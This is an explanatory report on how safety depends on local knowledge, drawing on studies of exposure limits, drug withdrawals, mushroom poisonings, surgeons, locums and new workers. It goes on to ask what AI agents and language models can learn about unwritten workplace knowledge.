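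Limits for some other substances differ more than those for silica. Schenk, Hansson and colleagues (2008), in *Occupational exposure limits*, compared the limits of 18 organisations. In a doctoral thesis, Schenk (2009) then looked for the causes of the widest gaps, where limits for the same substance differed by a factor of 100 or more. Schenk also found that limits within the European Union were moving towards the values that the European Commission recommends, though this convergence is incomplete. *Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in Communities Necessitate Review of Air Quality* cites a count of 1,400 compounds for which at least one EU country has set a limit, with no harmonised set across the Union. When a substance has no European limit, countries may use different methods and arrive at different numbers, according to the Dutch public health institute RIVM.

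One of those differences in method is the choice of "assessment factor". Suppose that rats show no harm from a vapour at 100 milligrams per cubic metre. Humans may be more sensitive than rats, some humans are more sensitive than others, and a job lasts longer than an experiment, so a committee divides that number by an assessment factor to set a limit for people. A committee that divides by 10 gets a limit of 10 milligrams, and one that divides by 100 gets a limit of 1, even though both used the same rat data. *Derivation of occupational exposure limits*, which analysed the methods used in Germany and the EU, found that the choice of these factors was one important reason why limits diverge.

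One committee may have been more cautious than another, or looked at a different kind of harm, so a hundredfold gap between two countries' limits doesn't mean that the chemical is a hundred times more dangerous in one of them. The choice of limit still matters, because employers act on it. An adviser who applied the British silica limit in a Spanish workshop could let people breathe twice as much dust as the Spanish limit allows.

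Regulators disagree about medicines, just as national guidelines differ on when a patient needs a scan. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched for every prescription medicine that any country had taken off the market because of suspected harm, and found 462. Only 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country.

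The figure of 179 may overstate how many drugs are forbidden in one country and in everyday use in another, since some may never have been sold in many other places. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, came closer to counting real conflicts. Many governments publish a list of the medicines they consider essential. Of 137 such lists, 136 included at least one medicine that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve on grounds of safety or lack of benefit, and the typical list had five. The lists included 97 such medicines in all. A place on a list doesn't prove that doctors prescribe the drug, and some of the lists were a decade old.

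The drugs are the same everywhere, and the evidence against them was often weak. For 71% of the withdrawals, Onakpoya and colleagues found nothing stronger than case reports, which describe patients who took the drug and became ill. Regulators can reasonably disagree when they have only case reports. Norway refused to register the painkiller diclofenac in 1987 and approved it in 2006. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, yet 105 countries list it as essential, and Charles and colleagues think it may still belong on those lists.

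A majority of lists can also be wrong. Almost 90% of the lists include diclofenac, but a 2014 study that Charles and colleagues cite recommended removing it from all of them because its heart risks were similar to those of rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn worldwide. Thioridazine, an antipsychotic that can disturb the heart's rhythm, was still on 39 lists although it was withdrawn worldwide in 2005.

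The absence of a ban is even weaker evidence. Onakpoya and colleagues found far fewer drug withdrawals per country in Africa than on any other continent, which they attribute largely to weak regulators and a lack of monitoring. They cite a WHO estimate that only 4% of African nations had even moderately developed systems for detecting harm from medicines. Someone who took the absence of a ban as a sign of safety would be most confident in the countries that monitored harm the least.

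### When the hazard itself is different

A habit of picking wild mushrooms can be safe in one place and deadly after the forager moves. Foragers learn to tell apart the kinds that grow where they live. *Diagnosis and Management of Amanita Phalloides Toxicity in the Emergency Department* notes that people often mistake the death cap for the paddy straw mushroom, which is popular in much of Asia. Both grow out of a cup at the base of the stem. Their spores differ in colour, but someone who has picked only where there are no death caps has had no reason to check.

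*Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise in poisonings in northern California after an unusually wet November in 2025. In a normal year, the state's poison control system receives reports of fewer than five suspected poisonings with the toxins found in death caps. Over the next 17 weeks it received 39. Three patients needed liver transplants and four died. Many of the patients had previously gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One of the dead, a 49-year-old man, had eaten mushrooms like the ones he used to eat in Mexico. The California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* reports 50 cases and still four deaths by 19 May.

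Nothing about the meal would have revealed the mistake. Death caps can taste good, cooking doesn't destroy the poison, and people usually feel well for at least six hours after eating. Even when symptoms start, a doctor may not recognise the cause. One of the four men who died had gone to an emergency department, which diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home, and he came back the next day.

The death cap is native to Europe, and biologists believe it reached the United States in contaminated soil. In 2025 it grew in places where it doesn't usually grow, so even people who knew the local woods well could not rely entirely on that knowledge. CDPH warns that people with years of experience sometimes can't tell the lookalikes apart.

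We can't calculate a rate from the outbreak. Brandecker and colleagues write that "many" patients had foraged abroad but give no number, and some cases had other explanations. One homeless woman ate mushrooms she had found in a bag on top of a bin. Nobody knows how many immigrants picked Californian mushrooms that winter using what they had learned at home and came to no harm. Newcomers aren't the only people who make mistakes. *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care* describes two Afghan boys, aged five and six, who died after eating death caps at a Polish refugee camp in 2021, but it also lists several edible European species that people in Europe commonly confuse with the death cap.

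### When a name or a colour changes its meaning

An American on a trip to Serbia ran out of his blood-pressure medicine, Dilacor XR, and took the prescription to a local pharmacy. Dilacor contains diltiazem in the United States, but in Serbia a different company sold digoxin under that name. Digoxin is a heart drug with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one. The pharmacist gave him digoxin, and he took it without noticing the difference. After he returned home, he was hospitalized with life-threatening poisoning.

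The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited this case when it warned Americans about filling prescriptions abroad. It had used 2003 data to compare American brand names with those in 28 other industrialised countries, and found 18 foreign products that shared a name with an American medicine but had a different active ingredient. They involve 15 American names, because some names were used for more than one drug abroad. Dilacor, for example, was a third drug in Brazil and a fourth in Argentina. Another 105 American names looked or sounded enough like the foreign name of a different drug that a pharmacist might confuse them. Prozac, the antidepressant, is one letter away from Prazac, a Danish blood-pressure drug.

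| Brand name | In the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flomax | Tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate | Morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory (Italy) |
| Norpramin | Desipramine, for depression | Omeprazole, for ulcers (Spain) |
| Rubex | Doxorubicin, for cancer | Vitamin C (Ireland) |
| Urex | Methenamine, for urinary infections | Furosemide, a water pill (Australia) |

The FDA thought a mix-up fairly unlikely for four of the 15 names, because the two products come in different forms. For another four, both products treat the same complaint, although the FDA still warned against swapping them without advice. With the remaining seven names, including Dilacor, a traveller could plausibly get a medicine for something else. The FDA did not say how many names it had compared, so no percentage can be calculated to compare with those for the hospital guidelines. It left out medicines sold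 without a prescription and considered its list incomplete.

In HealthDay (2006), Sharon Treat, who ran an association that favoured importing cheaper medicines, called the warning part of a government campaign against imports. Michael Cohen, the president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which had reported the Serbian case, said he was not against importing and that his organisation saw the problem often. Treat objected to how the government was using the risk, which doesn't cast much doubt on the list itself. The examples are now old, and some of the products are probably no longer sold, but the general problem remains. *WHODrug*, an article about an international dictionary of medicines, explains that one trade name can still cover different ingredients, and that the country of sale may help to tell them apart.

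Electrical wiring has the same problem, and a mistake there can kill at once. Black means different things in American and old British wiring, and its meaning has also changed within Britain. The British wiring standard, BS 7671, allowed new colours from 2004 and required them for new work from 2006. Larger buildings often have a three-phase supply, with three live wires and a neutral. Under the old code, the live wires were red, yellow and blue, and the neutral was black. Under the new one, the live wires are brown, black and grey, and the neutral is blue. A building extended after the change can have both codes behind the same panel, so a black or blue wire there could be either live or neutral.

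There seem to be no figures for how often this injures anyone. Electricians learn to test a wire before they touch it, whatever its colour, so they probably catch most misreadings. The man in Serbia had no such routine. He could have compared the ingredients printed on the old and new boxes, but he had no reason to, because the new box had the name he had asked for.

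## How much safety do skilled people lose when they work somewhere unfamiliar?

A surgeon who operates at two hospitals has the same training and skill at both. If her patients do worse at the hospital she knows less well, the difference roughly measures how much local knowledge matters for someone who already has the general skill. Such clean comparisons are rare because people who are new to a workplace are often new to the work as well, and employers may give them less help or worse jobs than everyone else. A bad first week can therefore have several causes.

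### Surgeons who work at more than one hospital

Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied about 34,000 coronary bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In a typical three-month period, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. One surgeon did 143 operations at his main hospital in 1995 and 74 at another. His patients' death rate, adjusted for how ill they were, was 0.7% at his main hospital and 3.6% at the other. Huckman and Pisano picked him because the contrast was so stark, and the second hospital may have had worse results whoever operated.

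To get past single cases, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the probability that a patient dies in hospital, the core of the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × (operations here) + β₂ × (operations elsewhere) + patient's age and illnesses

Both counts cover the surgeon's own bypass operations in the previous three months. If skill transferred fully between hospitals, β₁ and β₂ would be equal, because an operation would be equally good practice wherever the surgeon did it.

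The coefficients were −0.0111 for recent operations at the same hospital and −0.0007 for those at other hospitals. Ten more recent operations at the same hospital were therefore associated with about 10% lower odds of death, and ten more at other hospitals with less than 1% lower odds. An increase of one standard deviation at the same hospital (about 18 operations) was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the death rate, from a baseline of 1.8%. The equivalent increase elsewhere was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant.

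β₂ is not statistically significant, but its standard error is large enough that ten operations elsewhere could plausibly have cut the odds by 10% or raised them by 9%. A direct test of whether the two estimates differ is better evidence, and it showed a difference significant at the 3% level. The difference remained when Huckman and Pisano controlled for each surgeon's recent death rate across all hospitals, and when they allowed for fixed differences between hospitals. So neither weak surgeons nor bad hospitals seem to explain it.

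Surgeons may do better at hospitals where they operate often for reasons other than knowledge. A surgeon who brings a hospital a large part of its bypass business may get the best nurses and the best slots in the operating theatre. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's operations to the model, the effect of practice at that hospital shrank by about a quarter but remained significant. The difference between practice there and practice elsewhere was then significant only at the 13% level, perhaps because a surgeon's share and number of operations tend to rise together. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), therefore offers only "preliminary evidence" that familiarity is the reason. Surgeons may also do more of their work wherever it already goes well. Counting operations from the previous quarter reduces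 this problem, but a long-standing preference for one hospital could still affect the results.

Huckman and Pisano estimated what would happen if every surgeon who split his time between hospitals moved all his patients to his main one. A surgeon who had split his work 60/40 would see his patients' death rate fall from 3.00% to 2.68%. Across Pennsylvania, about 1,400 patients a year would change hospitals, and there would be about 12 fewer deaths out of roughly 600. The gain is modest, but these surgeons already knew both hospitals, so the study compares people who know a place well with people who know it a bit less well. It contains almost nothing about a surgeon's first day.

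Huesch (2011), in *Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes*, used 12,983 bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2004 to estimate how much of the variation in 16 outcomes came from the hospital, the surgeon, and the particular pairing of the two. The pairing had a small but meaningful influence on practices during the operation, the drugs patients went home with, and where they went after discharge. Almost all the variation in deaths and readmissions, however, came from unmeasured differences between patients and between hospitals.

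These findings probably don't contradict each other. By a rough calculation from Huckman and Pisano's figures, differences in a surgeon's recent practice at a hospital contribute a variance of (0.0111 × 17.7)² ≈ 0.04 to the log-odds of death. In a logistic model, chance alone contributes π²/3 ≈ 3.3. Their effect would therefore make up about 1% of the variation, and Huesch's method could easily miss it. The Massachusetts result supports the idea that a surgeon works differently in different hospitals, but it doesn't confirm that patients die as a result.

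### The first Wednesday in August

In England, newly qualified doctors start work on the first Wednesday in August, and most other junior doctors change posts on the same day. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* (Jen, Bottle and colleagues, 2009) compared emergency patients admitted on that day with those admitted on the last Wednesday in July, for every year from 2000 to 2008, with each group followed for a week.

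Of 151,844 July patients, 2,182 died, and of 147,897 August patients, 2,227 died. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation, year and other illnesses, the odds of death were 6% higher in August (odds ratio 1.06). The 95% confidence interval is 1.00 to 1.15 in the abstract but 1.00 to 1.13 in the results, and either way the finding is only just significant. At the July death rate, about 100 fewer August patients would have died over the nine years. The rise appeared among medical patients (8%) but not among surgical or cancer patients.

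This design can't separate unfamiliarity from inexperience, because newly qualified doctors start on the same day that other trainees move to a new hospital. In 2007 and 2008 the more senior trainees also moved on that date, which should have made outcomes worse if unfamiliar surroundings were the main problem. The odds were 8% higher in those two years, but the interval, 0.95 to 1.23, is too wide to show whether that differs from the other years. There were also about 4,000 fewer emergency admissions in August. If cautious new doctors or full wards changed who was admitted, the August patients may have been sicker in ways the records didn't show.

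In 2012 the NHS responded by requiring new graduates to spend at least four days shadowing the doctor they were about to replace, to give them local knowledge. Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin (2021), in *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality*, repeated the comparison for 2003 to 2019, with 644,018 admissions. The odds of death in August were 3% higher before the programme (interval 0.97 to 1.09) and 6% higher after it (0.98 to 1.14). Neither increase was statistically significant, nor was the difference between them.

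This result is compatible with the 6% figure, though people sometimes take it as a refutation. The value 1.06 is well inside both intervals, and the two studies share six years of data. The August effect may be small, or it may not exist. Balinskaite and colleagues say that they had too little statistical power to rule out a small benefit from shadowing. The shadowing programme also covered only new graduates. It did nothing for a doctor with three years' experience who moves from Leeds to Bristol, although her move is a much purer case of unfamiliarity.

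### Doctors who fill in

Locums (temporary doctors in Britain) should be the best test, since many are fully trained and change workplace every few weeks or even days. Ferguson, Stringer and colleagues (2024), in *Locum doctor working and quality and safety*, interviewed 130 people in England, including locums, their co-workers and patients. One locum who had signed up to four hospitals said each had a different layout for its store cupboards and a different code for paging a colleague. A practice manager complained of locums who prescribed drugs that weren't first choice in the practice's formulary, or made referrals that the area didn't allow, which left permanent staff with "quite a lot of tidying up" to do.

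Some locums protect themselves by taking shifts below their grade. One explained that a doctor qualified to work as a registrar will work as a senior house officer, a more junior grade, because he doesn't know the hospital that well. Unfamiliarity also helped occasionally. One patient said that a locum who was new to the case ordered the tests that led to a life-changing new treatment.

These accounts describe unfamiliarity convincingly, but they also describe other problems. Locums reported poor inductions and a lack of computer access, and one had worked during the pandemic in a practice that gave locums no gloves or aprons. Hostile colleagues told them less about patients. Some avoided decisions because they expected to be blamed. One official at a locum agency thought perhaps a fifth of agency doctors were there because they hadn't succeeded in permanent posts. Interviews can't show how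 much of the harm came from each cause, or how much harm there was overall.

A survey by Stringer, Ferguson and colleagues, *Locum doctors in English general practices* (2023), gives a better hint. Of the practices that answered, 49% rated locums worse than permanent doctors at following the organisation's policies and guidelines, but only 19% rated them worse at avoiding prescribing errors. This is roughly what one would expect of doctors who know medicine but don't know the practice. General prejudice against locums explains the gap less well, because it should have lowered both ratings. However, only 16% of the practices approached sent a usable reply, and more than half the replies came from practice managers, who may notice a breach of policy sooner than a wrong dose.

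Grigoroglou, Walshe and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors*, used records rather than opinions to compare consultations with locum and permanent GPs at 407 English practices between 2010 and 2022. They found no clear difference on seven of ten indicators of hazardous prescribing. (The figure in the abstract is eight of eleven, but the results list ten.) Locums did worse on one indicator, more often giving anti-inflammatory drugs to older patients without anything to protect the stomach. They did better on the other two, one of which was for combining such drugs with blood thinners, which locums did less often.

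This is good evidence that locums are competent but poor evidence about their local knowledge, because all ten indicators are rules that hold in every practice in the country. A doctor could score perfectly on them and still get the first-choice antibiotic wrong on every ward she visited. The gaps were wider on the study's other measures, which are closer to local habits. Locums had 21% higher odds of prescribing an antibiotic, 15% lower odds of referring a patient and 20% lower odds of ordering a test. Grigoroglou and colleagues speculate that locums know less about each practice's prescribing guidelines, or give in more readily to patients who ask for a prescription. They also suspect that some practices restrict what locums may order, in which case the lower odds of testing would reflect the practice more than the doctor.

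The records also did not distinguish a locum on her second day from one who had covered the same practice for years. An American study by Daniel Blumenthal and colleagues, which followed 1.8 million hospitalised Medicare patients, did split doctors by time in the organisation. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths within 30 days between patients of locums and patients of regular staff, according to Shute's *Substitute Physicians Are Safe for Patients, Study Shows* (2017). Stays were slightly longer and spending somewhat higher with locums, according to Harvard's *If fill in physicians provide care hospital mortality stays steady* (2017).

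The overall comparison hides a difference between newer and longer-serving locums. According to Grigoroglou and colleagues' summary of the study, mortality was significantly higher for patients of locums who had worked in the organisation for less than 60 days, but no different for patients of those who had been there longer. That fits the idea that locums and hospital staff need time to get used to each other. But hospitals can also end a poor locum's contract before 60 days, so the longer-serving group may have had lower mortality partly because it contained better doctors.

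### New workers and injuries

Outside medicine, the person at risk is usually the newcomer. In *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination*, Huizinga, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied new recruits at a large factory because the risk of injury may be greatest early in a job. Most studies of that risk group inexperienced workers with experienced ones who have changed employer. *Job tenure and work injuries*, by Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013), separates them. The researchers followed 58,271 Italian men in manual jobs, counted injuries that kept them off work for more than three days, and recorded both how long each man had been in his current job and how many years he had already worked in the same industry.

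| Earlier experience in the industry | Injuries per 100 worker-years, first six months in the job | After two years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| 1 to 5 years | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| More than 5 years | 7.6 | 6.2 |

Men with more than five years in the industry still had about 23% more injuries in their first six months in a new job than similar men who had been in theirs for over two years. For men with less than a year in the industry, the difference was 53%. General experience evidently matters a lot, since a veteran who had just changed jobs got hurt slightly less often than a man who had started his job with little experience and been there two years. But Bena and colleagues suggest that it takes at least a year in a new company to become as safe as the longest-serving staff.

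A fourth group, men with no recorded experience, doesn't fit the pattern. They had only 8.1 injuries per 100 worker-years in their first six months, far fewer than men with a few months' experience. Many were young apprentices in their first job, and the ones who stayed tended to have found good, safe employers. Most of those over 30 were immigrants, whose years of work abroad didn't appear in Italian records. If selection can make complete beginners look safer than people with some practice, it could also account for part of the veterans' 23%.

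The work itself could also contribute to the difference, because established staff sometimes refuse the most dangerous tasks, which then go to whoever has just arrived. On the other hand, "experience in the industry" included earlier contracts with the same company, so some of the men counted as newcomers already knew the site. That would make the true effect of unfamiliarity larger than the table suggests. Research on mines has the same difficulties, and *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health* describes earlier findings on experience as mixed.

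The Italian figures for the first six months are much more useful than the dramatic claim that 67% of accidents happen in the first month. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* (Caner, 2026) repeats that claim, attributing it to technical institutes in Bhutan in the text and to South Korean industry in a table. Whatever its source, the 67% is a share of accidents, not an accident rate. If two thirds of the workers at a site have just started, they will have two thirds of the accidents even if they are no more accident-prone than anyone else.

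### An agent as the newcomer

An agent on the ward with bed 12 would be in much the same position as a locum on her first night. It would know what gentamicin does but not know about the six o'clock dose. The results for the surgeons and the Italian veterans give reason to expect that general ability, however good, will leave some gap of this kind. Older industries already assume one, which is why many ports put a local pilot aboard visiting ships and railways make drivers learn a route first. A hospital should therefore not treat an agent's score on a medical exam as an estimate of how safely it will work on a particular ward.

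The 10% figure from Pennsylvania and the 6% figure from England can't be applied to AI agents, because they count only the harm that remained after other people had intervened. A nurse may question a locum's odd dose, for example, or a practice manager may correct the referrals. Whether anyone questions an agent's order depends on how the hospital has set up the agent, and an agent can place orders faster than a pharmacist can read them. A human newcomer has also worked on other wards, notices when a colleague hesitates, and can take a junior shift until she knows the new ward. An agent that sees only the chart and the prescribing screen can't notice that hesitation, and it takes whatever role its owner assigns.

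In some ways the agent is better off than a person new to the hospital. It doesn't need gloves that someone might withhold, and it has no career to protect by avoiding decisions. If the hospital gives it the formulary and the protocols, it can read all of them before its first order, which a locum on a night shift does not do. Some of what a surgeon gains at her own hospital probably comes from working with the same team, and this has no obvious equivalent in writing a prescription. Other differences put the agent at a disadvantage, and none of the studies gives a basis for estimating the net effect.

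Counting deaths would also be an impractical way for a hospital to find out what its agent is missing, since nearly 300,000 admissions in England were barely enough to detect a 6% difference. The hospital would learn more, and much sooner, by counting how often the agent's orders depart from the hospital's own rules.

The human penalty also shrinks as people get used to a place. Surgeons improve at a hospital by operating there, and the Italian workers got hurt less as the months went by. A model's internal numbers don't normally change while it works, so the agent will be as new to the ward after a year as it was on the first night, unless someone records its mistakes there and gives it that record the next time.

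## What can a model learn from text about knowledge that nobody wrote down?

A language model may learn things that nobody has explained in writing, because text can reveal more than its writers meant to state. For example, a chat log can show how a good support worker calms an angry customer, even if she has never explained it to anyone, and a model trained on thousands of such logs may learn to do the same. No model has read a ward pharmacist's warning about the six o'clock dose if she gives it only aloud, and a model that could learn only what people state in writing couldn't learn it. People disagree about how much unstated knowledge models can learn from text.

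### The case that models would have to live among experts

Collins has criticised artificial intelligence for missing what experts know but cannot say since the days when programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into code. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models come much closer to human learning because they absorb language in bulk, but denies that learning from the internet is the same as joining a society. A child, he argues, learns to speak and to tell truth from lies in a family, and later joins smaller groups, such as chemists or bricklayers, each with its own unstated understandings. A model is not raised in this way, and its developers try to correct its behaviour after it has learned from text.

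Collins and Thorne give an example from physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins once sent several of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them praised its text, equations and figures, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations kept returning to the same few people, and the paper resembled a style of attack on relativity that had long gone stale. Someone could perhaps turn one of these reasons into a rule, such as a limit on self-citations, but it would be hard to say what the limit should be. Physicists learn to judge such things largely by talking to each other, and no model takes part in those conversations. Similarly, a hospital's staff may all know which protocols on its server nobody follows any more.

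Collins and Thorne also explain why the written record always lags behind practice. By the time the laser builders' rule about short leads reached print, other laboratories had new habits that nobody had described. A model trained on everything published up to last year would still miss whatever people had only just begun to tell each other. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a paper from the same school of thought, sorts the failures of models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where models get their information.

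This is mostly an argument about what developers have given models so far. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might find the physicists' criteria by chance from written sources alone, since fringe journals look different in the citation record. They also accept that models can now handle speech, or soon will, so someone could place one among the physicists to listen. They doubt that listening would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among these scientists and still lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that they had all been through. That is a reason to plan a model's education better, but it doesn't show that such an education is impossible.

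Another of Collins's ideas gives some support to the view that a model can learn unwritten knowledge from text. He holds that in some senses "language contains practice", so that a person who talks with a group for long enough can pass as a member without ever doing its work. He and his colleagues have tested this with imitation games, in which a judge questions hidden people and tries to pick out the impostor. If people can learn that much about a practice from talk, a model might learn a good part of it from a record of the talk. This is harder for safety knowledge, because Collins means immersion in a group's *local* language, and very little of what nurses on one ward say to each other is transcribed.

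### Budding's case that models have tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. Budding uses a definition of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 with neural networks in mind. Davies wanted it to cover cases between a program that has a rule written into its code and a system that merely behaves as if it followed the rule. He set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

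Davies's first condition, which he calls *semantic description*, is that the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower clearly do.

*Causal systematicity* is the most important condition. A single mechanism inside the network must produce "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location, however it is worded. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the condition. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by altering part of each. Changing a shared mechanism changes all the Eiffel Tower answers together, whereas changing one memorised sentence leaves the others as they were.

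Finally, *syntactic structure* requires inputs with the same meaning to share a feature that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies thought neural networks failed this requirement because they represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases have no feature exactly in common. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding replies that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same processing, even without an exact match.

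The evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early model that is very small by current standards. They looked for the place where GPT-J stored a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and altered the numbers there so that the model's output put the tower in Rome. These edits usually carried over to rewordings of the statement and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if a shared mechanism were at work. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits worked about as well in places where the search had not located the fact, so it is unclear what the edits reveal about storage. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding's doctoral thesis from later in 2025, examines two methods of this kind and reaches much the same verdict.

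Budding and Collins could both be right, because they mean different things by "tacit". Budding uses Davies's definition, which concerns how a system holds a rule, while Collins's three kinds concern what stops people from telling it to others. Guidebooks give the location of the Eiffel Tower, so it isn't tacit in Collins's sense, but GPT-J would hold it tacitly in Davies's. The same is true of the health ministry's rule about kidney tests if a model learned it from the ministry's website. So we can't conclude from Budding's argument that a model knows the pharmacist's warning.

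Text can also teach a model rules indirectly, without stating them. Models follow rules of grammar that most writers could not state. They can learn these rules without an explanation because the sentences in their training text follow them. A model might learn the unstated rules of a trade in the same way, if enough of the trade's work is done in writing.

### Skill that shows up in transcripts

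Some trades leave a lot of writing behind. Engineers argue on forums about which warning lights they can ignore. Software companies publish post-mortems, which describe what failed and what the staff tried first, including what didn't work. Call centres keep transcripts. A reader can see people using their skills in these texts, even though nobody produced them to record those skills.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could extract a skill from such records. The study used real online chats between maths tutors and young children, each ending with a mistake by the child. Other researchers had already asked expert tutors how they would reply to each mistake, and had interviewed experts to produce a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the conversations with both novice and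 expert replies and had it write its own guide. Then 456 people who had never tutored maths replied to children's mistakes, some with one of the guides and some with none. GPT-4o's guide brought novices closer to the experts than the experts' own guide did.

This is good evidence that experts' behaviour can contain more than their explanations, but it covers a narrow skill. Tutoring by chat happens entirely in text, so the transcript leaves out very little of it. GPT-4o, now several generations old, scored the replies for being useful, caring and human-sounding, and experienced tutors rated only a sample as a check. Those scores don't show whether any child learned more maths. The researchers' analysis suggests that the tutoring model had mainly captured how experts word a reply.

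The best-known workplace evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American software firm, most of them in the Philippines. An assistant built on an early GPT model read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The firm introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare the change in each worker's output with the change among colleagues who didn't have it yet. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers, while the best workers became a little faster but their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant.

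Several findings suggest that the assistant raised output by passing on skill, not just by saving typing. The developers had trained the model on the firm's past chats, labelled with how each one turned out and whether a top performer had handled it. After the firm introduced the assistant, weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. When the software broke down and made no suggestions, workers who had used it still did better than before they got it. But some of what they learned was probably already in writing, because the assistant also linked to the firm's technical documents.

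Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomised experiment with a similar assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff who had it finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but the number of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change significantly. The weakest staff gained most. The top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because using the assistant led them to keep customers waiting while they attended to other chats.

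Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small rise in the share of chats that ended with the problem solved, so the assistants may also pass on some technical skill. But in the tutoring study and at Alibaba, the clearest gains were in how people dealt with a child or a customer. A transcript records almost all of that part of the work. It would record much less of a crane crew's caution about the ground by the east gate, which shows mainly in where they park the crane.

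### How much of a judgement can people put into words?

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure what is left over once people have stated every criterion they can. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements, from fields that include mathematics, software, law, journalism and fiction. The judgements are real ones, such as whether a project accepted a piece of code or readers voted for a story. For each of 42 tasks, the researchers trained models to predict the judgement in three ways:

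- from checks that a computer program can run, such as whether the code passes its tests;
- from those checks plus criteria stated in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applied to each text;
- from the text itself together with the criteria and their scores, so that the model could also learn whatever the criteria had missed.

They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The share of the predictable judgement that words can carry is then

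share = (AUC with stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with the full text − 0.5)

For readers' votes on short stories, the two scores were 0.665 and 0.792. These are 0.165 and 0.292 above 0.5, so stated criteria accounted for about 57% of the predictable judgement. The researchers call the rest an articulability gap, and they found one in every field. Stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable judgement in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review.

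The researchers may have missed some criteria, but they estimated that undiscovered ones would add very little, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. Better wording and more capable judges didn't close the gaps either. It is less certain that the full model had learned taste rather than some irrelevant cue, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. As the researchers controlled for more of these cues, the model's score on the story task fell towards 0.73. At 0.73, the share would be about 72%, so the gap seems real, but its size depends on the controls.

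Spangher and colleagues find that gaps tend to be larger when more people take part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a group, but they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. The predictors were built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might learn more from the same texts.

Most of these judgements concern taste, but safety rules may have similar gaps. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

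The study is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to learn unwritten judgement, because the full models learned something that the stated criteria left out. But they needed large collections of texts labelled with people's decisions. The equivalent for bed 12 would be years of the ward's drug orders, with the pharmacist's changes marked. A model trained on those might well learn that she keeps moving the second dose of gentamicin, even if nobody had written down why. The hospital may have such a record, but it is private.

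### Laboratory troubleshooting, on paper and at the bench

OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as well as expert virologists on questions about laboratory work, which ought to be harder to learn from text than customer support because much of the skill is manual. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Scientists usually learn these things from colleagues and from their own failures. The result comes from Justen (2025), *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which ran 27 models ten times each on the test's text-only questions. The best score rose more than fourfold between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025.

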